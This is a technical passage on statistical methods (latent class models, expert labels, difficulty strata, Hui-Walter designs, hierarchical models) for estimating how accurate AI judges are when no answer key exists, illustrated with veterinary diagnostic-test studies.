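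The comparison partly favours the multivariate probit model, because Cerullo and colleagues used that model to generate the uneven data. Its flexibility also requires many parameters. With five judges, it has 31 parameters for 31 free frequencies, so priors matter a lot. They can also have effects that aren't obvious. In the simulations by Keddie and colleagues, for example, the prior for b implied a median correlation of 0.23 between tests, with a 95% range from 0 to 0.82. Cerullo and colleagues, who calculated these figures, recommend setting priors directly on the correlations, and their software lets an analyst require the correlations to be positive.

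Requiring positive correlations suits judges from similar model families, but it would be a mistake for a panel of specialists with different blind spots.

### A few trusted labels

In 2008, Albert and Dodd proposed a remedy for the problem they had warned about. Experts establish the truth for some cases, and the model uses these labeled cases together with the unlabeled ones. A labeled case contributes the probability of its verdicts given the known truth, while an unlabeled case contributes the usual sum over both possible truths. The National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard* summarizes their work and reports that even a small percentage of labeled cases made the estimates insensitive to the form of dependence the analyst assumed.

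The table above shows why labels are useful. All four rows imply the same probability for every pattern of verdicts, but they differ in how often a unanimous panel is wrong. If experts check 300 unanimous verdicts, they should find about 13 mistakes under the first row, 29 under the second, 4 under the third and 19 under the fourth. These differences are large enough to rule out at least some of the rows, which no number of unlabeled verdicts could do.

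Koukounari and colleagues note that Albert and Dodd's simulations used six tests with the same sensitivity and specificity. Most panels of AI judges are more complicated than that. Koukounari and colleagues extended the simulations to tests of different quality and also concluded that some trusted labels are necessary when the disease is rare, but the coding error invalidates their results for the random-effects model.

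Zhang and Martinez found a similar benefit with AI judges. In the 35 settings where J was positive, labeling 10% of the items cut the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 0.122 to 0.027. In three settings with a J of about 0.16, labeling 5% of the items (five to seven items) cut the average error from 0.286 to 0.030. These figures are too optimistic for ordinary use, because the researchers chose labeled items whose share of correct answers closely matched that of the whole set, and the share in a random sample of seven items could easily be far off.

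The labels didn't help the model identify which of the other items were correct. With 5% labeled and a J of about 0.16, the model ranked the unlabeled items worse than before, because it no longer assumed the judge was better than guessing and so sometimes got the direction wrong. Labels on some items can reveal a judge's error rates, but they add little information about another item if the judge's verdicts on it are uninformative.

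The method works only if the expert labels are more reliable than the panel where the models disagree. If experts wrongly overrule 3% of correct unanimous verdicts, the 1.4% in the third row will look like 4.4%, close to the figure for the first row. Teams often save money by sending experts only disputed items, but then they can't directly measure how often a unanimous panel is wrong, as they could with a random sample that includes unanimous verdicts.

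## Estimating error rates separately by difficulty

A model with a difficulty term estimates each item's difficulty from the same few verdicts it uses to estimate the truth. This isn't necessary when a feature recorded before the judging, such as the subject or the length of the answer, already separates hard items from easy ones. The analyst can then sort the items into strata by that feature and fit the basic latent class model to each stratum separately. This stratified latent class model assumes constant error rates within each stratum but lets them differ between strata.

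Three judges are still enough, because each stratum supplies seven free frequencies for its own seven parameters.

In the running example, three judges are right on 95% of easy items and 55% of hard ones, and half the answers are correct. On an even mix of easy and hard items, the basic model estimated their accuracy at 82% instead of 75%. The covariance of two judges' verdicts is 0.25 × 0.9² = 0.2025 among easy items and 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025 among hard ones. From these covariances, the three-judge formulas recover a J of exactly 0.9 for easy items and 0.1 for hard ones.

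The analyst can then reweight the results to any mix of easy and hard items. On a set with 30% easy items, the judges' accuracy is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.55, or 67%. Fitting the basic model directly to verdicts on that set would give 75%.

Sensitivity and specificity need separate weights if the share of correct answers differs between strata. Let w be a stratum's share of the target items and θ the share of its answers that are correct. Then, summing over strata,

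sensitivity = Σ wθ × (sensitivity in the stratum) / Σ wθ

specificity = Σ w(1 − θ) × (specificity in the stratum) / Σ w(1 − θ)

Suppose 30% of the items are easy, and 80% of the easy answers and 40% of the hard ones are correct. Easy items then account for 46% of the correct answers but only 12.5% of the wrong ones. The judges' overall sensitivity is therefore 73% and their overall specificity 60%, although the two rates are equal within each stratum.

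The analyst also has to assume that the judges do better than guessing in every stratum, an assumption that is least safe for the hard items. An accuracy of 45% on hard items would produce the same verdicts as 55%, but the true accuracy on the set with 30% easy items would then be 60% instead of 67%.

### What to sort by

The average pass rate of many models, which Zhou and colleagues used, is probably the measure closest to what people mean by difficulty. But it requires an answer key, and a team with a good key can score its judges directly. Mistakes in the key also concentrate in the hardest stratum, because few models give the same wrong answer as the key. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong and all of those questions fall in the hardest quarter, a fifth of the key's answers for that quarter are wrong.

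Zhou and colleagues also tried an estimate that needs no key. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answer each question eight times and measured how much its answers varied. If pⱼ is the share of the eight attempts that gave answer j, the score is

difficulty = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 8

The score is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if all eight differ. A split of five, two and one gives 0.43. The score reproduced their main trends, but it has two weaknesses. A question that reliably misleads the model scores 0, the same as a trivial one. A question with four options can't score above 0.67, so multiple-choice and open questions need separate scales.

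Subject, length and the number of answer options are easy to record and don't depend on any model's opinion. They can matter a lot. The web-agent judges, for example, missed most successes on long runs, and Zhou and colleagues found that judges did worse than guessing on hard questions with three or four options, but not on open-ended questions or those with ten options. However, any one subject contains both easy and hard questions, so these features usually sort items by difficulty only roughly.

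A team could also measure difficulty by how long an expert takes to check each answer. But the expert would then have to check every item, so the team might as well use the expert's labels. Checking time also measures difficulty for people rather than for AI, and in Cong and colleagues' study of news summaries, human and AI raters hardly agreed on which summaries were hard to judge.

Classifying items as hard when the judges being scored disagree about them is circular, and it can make accuracy seem to depend heavily on difficulty even when all items are equally hard. If three judges are each right 75% of the time on every item and err independently, the basic model would score them correctly. They are unanimous on 44% of items, and their unanimous verdicts are right 96% of the time. On the other items, each judge is right only 58% of the time.

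The latent class model fails in both of these strata. Among the unanimous items, the verdicts always match, so every judge's estimated error rate is zero. Among the rest, each pair of judges agrees on only a third of the items, so all three covariances are negative and the formulas have no solution. Defining the strata by disagreement among models outside the panel avoids this, provided that those models don't share the panel's accidental errors.

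### How many hard items it takes

Stratifying works in theory because the formulas use exact frequencies. With real data, the verdicts are least informative in the hard stratum, where people most need to know how good the judges are.

On hard items, each verdict in the running example is nearly a coin toss. With n items, the covariance of two judges' verdicts has a standard error of about 0.25/√n. The true covariance is only 0.0025, which equals one standard error with 10,000 hard items and two with 40,000. Far fewer items are needed if an expert labels them, since 400 labeled hard items put a judge's accuracy of 55% two standard errors above guessing.

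When half the answers are correct and the judges are equally good, the covariance equals its standard error at about n = 1/J⁴ items, so the number of items needed falls quickly as judges improve. On mathematics problems that models solved only 20 to 30% of the time, the best judges tested by Zhou and colleagues levelled off at a balanced accuracy of about 0.7, or a J of 0.4. At that level, the covariance reaches one standard error with about 40 items and two with about 160.

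With a J of 0.1 and 500 hard items, the estimates are mostly noise. The formulas have no solution in about half of such studies, because the product of the three covariances is negative. In another 30%, one judge appears to be worse than guessing. Only about 20% give three positive J's, and those tend to be too high. If all three covariances are one standard error above their true value, the estimated accuracy on hard items is 62% instead of 55%.

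Estimating the share of correct answers is harder still, because the analyst gets it from the third moment T, which depends on the product of three J's. If 40% of the hard answers are correct, T is 0.24 × 0.2 × 0.1³ = 0.000048, and the analyst needs nearly 7 million hard questions, more than anyone has, for T to equal its standard error.

### Two judges and two groups

Hui and Walter's design can estimate error rates with only two judges, but it needs groups that differ in the share of correct answers and have the same error rates. Sorting by difficulty conflicts with this, because it is meant to separate questions on which the error rates differ. Each group supplies three free frequencies. Each new group adds only one unknown if the error rates are shared. Otherwise every group has five unknowns, and adding groups never supplies enough frequencies to estimate them.

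Splitting items into easy and hard violates the condition of equal error rates, although the groups look suitable because models get more of the easy questions right. Suppose models answer 80% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones correctly, and two judges are each right about 90% of the easy answers and 80% of the hard ones. The two-group equations then give these results.

| | True value, easy items | True value, hard items | Two-group estimate |
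|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% | 96% |
| Specificity | 90% | 80% | 73% |
| Share correct, easy items | 80% | | 68% |
| Share correct, hard items | | 40% | 24% |

Both estimated error rates fall outside the range of the true ones. The model also fits all six frequencies exactly, so the analyst gets no warning.

Veterinary researchers have often met this problem, since they rarely have a perfect test and many of their animals live in distinct groups. In *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, Rydevik, Innocent and McKendrick (2018) planned a trial of a tuberculosis test for cattle, some of which would be vaccinated. Because a vaccine can change how a test behaves, they gave vaccinated and unvaccinated animals separate error rates, which meant they needed a high-prevalence and a low-prevalence population of each. These four populations supply 12 free frequencies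 for 12 unknowns: four sensitivities, four specificities and four prevalences. They warn that using vaccinated and unvaccinated cattle as the two populations instead would mean assuming that the tests are equally accurate in both, which may not be reasonable.

An oversight team could copy this design by having a weak and a strong model each answer the same easy and hard questions. Within each level of difficulty, the judges would have to be equally good at checking both models' answers. That is doubtful, because judges catch far fewer of the mistakes that strong models make.

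Marquetoux, Vignes and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the accuracy of the IDvet serological test for Mycoplasma bovis*, looked for evidence that the condition held. *Mycoplasma bovis* is a bacterium that New Zealand is trying to eradicate from its cattle. Nearly 59,000 slaughtered animals had a blood test for antibodies and a throat swab for the bacterium's DNA. The researchers split the animals by island. The estimated prevalence was about 2% in the North Island and 7 to 8% in the South Island.

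As a check, they moved the cut-off for a positive blood test. This should change the blood test's estimated error rates but not the swab's, and it should not change the estimated prevalence. With the split by island, the swab's estimated sensitivity stayed between 42% and 45% at every cut-off. When they split the animals by age or type of farm instead, the swab's estimated accuracy shifted with the blood test's cut-off. They concluded that one or both tests probably performed differently across those groups, and kept the split by island.

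If a judge gives a score instead of a bare verdict, an oversight team can run the same check by moving the acceptance threshold. But passing the check doesn't show that the swab's accuracy is the same on both islands. If the blood test performs equally on both, its error rates cancel out of the equations for the swab, whatever the cut-off, so the swab's estimates hold steady even if the swab works better on one island. A team with two judges should therefore move each judge's threshold in turn.

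Others have argued for equal accuracy without testing it. In *Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests*, Bodenham, Mazeri and colleagues (2021) studied two blood tests for brucellosis, a bacterial infection, in Tanzanian livestock. They fitted separate models for cattle, sheep and goats, and in each model split the animals into those from pastoralist communities and those from other communities. They assumed each test was equally accurate in both groups because the animals were mostly of similar breeds, sampling had covered different seasons, and the laboratories had used the same protocols.

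A stratum can contain very little data, even in a large study. The study had 2,508 sheep, but the estimated prevalence was 3.3% in one group and 0.5% in the other, so only about 60 sheep had been exposed. One test's estimated sensitivity was 41% in sheep (95% interval 24 to 64%) and 62% in cattle (44 to 79%), and these intervals are too wide to tell whether the test is less sensitive in sheep. Bodenham and colleagues also allowed the two tests' errors to be correlated, which left eight unknowns to estimate from six frequencies, so the estimates relied partly on priors.

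### Regression on recorded features

Strata waste information if accuracy changes smoothly with difficulty, because each stratum's estimates ignore the neighbouring ones. A latent class regression uses all the items at once. Ouyang and Xu (2021), in *Identifiability of Latent Class Models with Covariates*, study a model that, for accept-or-reject verdicts, reads

log odds that the answer is correct = β₀ + β₁x

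log odds that judge k accepts = γₖ + λₖz

Here x and z are recorded features, which may be the same. Each judge has one γ for correct answers and another for wrong ones.

They ask when unlimited data would determine all the coefficients, and show that an earlier set of conditions (Huang and Bandeen-Roche, 2004) was not sufficient. In addition to conditional independence, their own result requires the following:

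- There must be at least as many free frequencies as parameters for items with the same features. For K judges this means 2ᴷ − 1 ≥ 2K + 1, which three judges satisfy exactly.
- The coefficients and features must be finite.
- No feature may be constant across items or an exact combination of the others.
- The judges must provide three sufficiently distinct sources of information about the truth. With three judges, this means that none of them is a pure guesser.

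A looser version of the last condition requires only three judges, and guarantees a unique answer for all but a negligible set of parameter values. These results don't establish how many items are needed. Three judges with a J of 0.1 meet every condition, but the analyst would still need millions of items to estimate the share of correct answers.

The model also uses the same slope λ for correct and wrong answers, so a feature that makes a judge accept fewer correct answers must also make it accept fewer wrong ones. The model therefore can't represent difficulty that lowers both sensitivity and specificity. In the running example, moving from easy to hard items lowers the log odds of accepting a correct answer by 2.74 and raises the log odds of accepting a wrong one by the same amount, which a single slope can't produce.

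Ouyang and Xu's model would suit a feature such as an adviser's persuasiveness, which makes judges accept more answers, both correct and wrong. To model difficulty, the analyst should give each judge separate slopes for correct and wrong answers, much as Elie and Coste did for the smear test. With one yes-or-no feature, this is the same as fitting two strata separately.

### Letting rates vary around a mean

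When there are many small groups, a hierarchical model is a compromise between one shared error rate and a separate rate for each group. It assumes that the groups' rates vary around a common mean, and it estimates both the mean and how much the rates vary. The estimates for groups with little data then draw more on data from the other groups.

Bermingham, Handel and colleagues (2015), in *Hui and Walter's latent-class model extended to estimate diagnostic test properties*, let the sensitivity of tuberculosis tests vary between outbreaks in cattle herds. They used data from 41 outbreaks in Northern Ireland, with a skin test and an inspection after slaughter, and 38 in the Republic of Ireland, with the same skin test and a blood test. Letting sensitivity vary greatly improved the fit. They compared models using a common measure that penalises complexity, on which a difference of 10 is already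 decisive. The score fell by 94 and 101 in two analyses of the northern data and by 48 in the southern data.

The average sensitivities changed less. In one northern analysis, the skin test's sensitivity fell from 81% to 77% and the inspection's from 33% to 27%. In the southern data, both rose by a few points. So a model that ignores variation between groups can fit much worse and still get the averages roughly right, although we can't tell from these data which averages were closer to the truth.

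Missing data had a larger effect. Many animals with a skin test had no inspection result. In simulated data where the skin test had a sensitivity of 60%, a model that left those animals out estimated 74%, while one that included them estimated 60%. An oversight team has similar missing data if it sends only some answers to a second judge, such as those the first judge accepted.

Bermingham and colleagues dropped varying specificity from their model because the tests they let vary had specificities close to 100%, except for the blood test at about 94%. When nearly every positive is a true one, a test's sensitivity in a herd is roughly the share of the other test's positives that it also detects. AI judges accept wrong answers much more often than these tests give false positives, so their agreement is much harder to interpret.

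Borrowing data from other strata can also bias the estimate for the hard stratum. Suppose a judge's accuracy varies between strata with a standard deviation of 10 points around a mean of 75%. The hard stratum's own data give an estimate of 55%, with a standard error of 20 points. The model gives those data a weight of 10²/(10² + 20²) = 0.2 and estimates 71%. If the true accuracy is 55%, the model makes the judge look almost as accurate on hard questions as on the rest, because the hard stratum had the least informative data. Making the mean depend on measured difficulty reduces this problem.

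### Bounding the judge's errors with a few labels

Expert labels in each stratum supply much of the missing information, but error rates estimated from only a few labels are very noisy. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) combine a small labeled set with a much larger set scored only by the judge. They estimate the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but constrain each error rate to a 75% interval based on the labels.

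For example, if a judge rejected 6 of 10 wrong answers in the labeled set, its estimated specificity must lie between about 0.42 and 0.74. If it rejected 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 0.54 to 0.65. These limits stop the estimates from drifting to implausible values when labels are scarce.

The stratified version sorts items into equal-sized bins by the judge's confidence, estimates everything separately in each bin, and averages the failure rates. Without labels, sorting by confidence would be risky for the same reason as sorting by disagreement. Here experts have checked answers in every bin, so the error rates don't have to rely on agreement between judges.

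Shen and colleagues tested this on two main tasks: estimating how often a small model misclassified comments as toxic or harmless, and estimating how often a model gave unsafe answers. Without strata, the method cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. With strata, the cut was up to about 23% on the first task and more than 30% on the second when labels were few. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 30% cut is equivalent to having about 43% more labels. Doubling the number of labels would halve the error, so a team that can afford that many would do better to buy them.

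The limits also introduce bias. A 75% interval misses the true value about a quarter of the time, so both intervals in a given bin contain the true values only a little over half the time. The observed biases were small, but Shen and colleagues prove that in a simpler case, where the analyst fixes the error rates at slightly wrong values, the bias remains no matter how much data is collected. With enough labels, the unconstrained method is therefore more accurate. When failures are rare, the rate at which the judge rejects good answers matters most, because even a small mistake in that rate applies to nearly all the items.

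### Difficulty that remains within strata

No recorded feature sorts items perfectly by difficulty, so a stratum can still mix easy and hard items, which brings back the original problem on a smaller scale. This would happen in the running example if the judges faced equal numbers of easy and hard items and the analyst sorted the items with a feature that is sometimes wrong.

| Items sorted correctly | "Easy" stratum: true accuracy | Estimated | "Hard" stratum: true accuracy | Estimated | Estimated average (true value 75%) |
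|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 75% | 82% | 75% | 82% | 82% |
| 80% | 87% | 90% | 63% | 71% | 80% |
| 95% | 93% | 94% | 57% | 61% | 78% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 55% | 55% | 75% |

A feature that sorts 80% of items correctly removes less than a quarter of the bias in the average. The larger error is in the "hard" stratum, because the few easy items sorted into it produce far more agreement than all the hard ones together. Reweighting to a harder set gives that stratum more influence. With 30% of items in the "easy" stratum, the estimate is 77% and the true accuracy is 70%.

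Expert labels in each stratum would avoid this bias, but reweighting would still assume that the "hard" items in the target are as hard as those in the original set. If the target comes from a tougher exam or a stronger answering model, its "hard" items may well be harder, and the reweighted score would then still be too high.

Strata are a better choice than a continuous difficulty term when a recorded feature explains most of the variation in accuracy and the hard stratum has either plenty of items or some expert labels. They work with three judges, while a continuous term needs at least four. They also don't require all the judges to find the same items hard, so they suit a panel of specialists. To apply the estimated error rates to a new set, the analyst only has to count the items in each stratum.

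A continuous difficulty term is more useful when four or more judges have assessed every item and no feature recorded in advance predicts which items they will get wrong. With enough judges, an analyst can also combine the two methods by sorting items into strata by a recorded feature, then adding a difficulty term within each stratum for differences the feature does not capture. The hard stratum would then have even more parameters to estimate from the same weak verdicts, so the combination needs expert labels there more than either method does alone.
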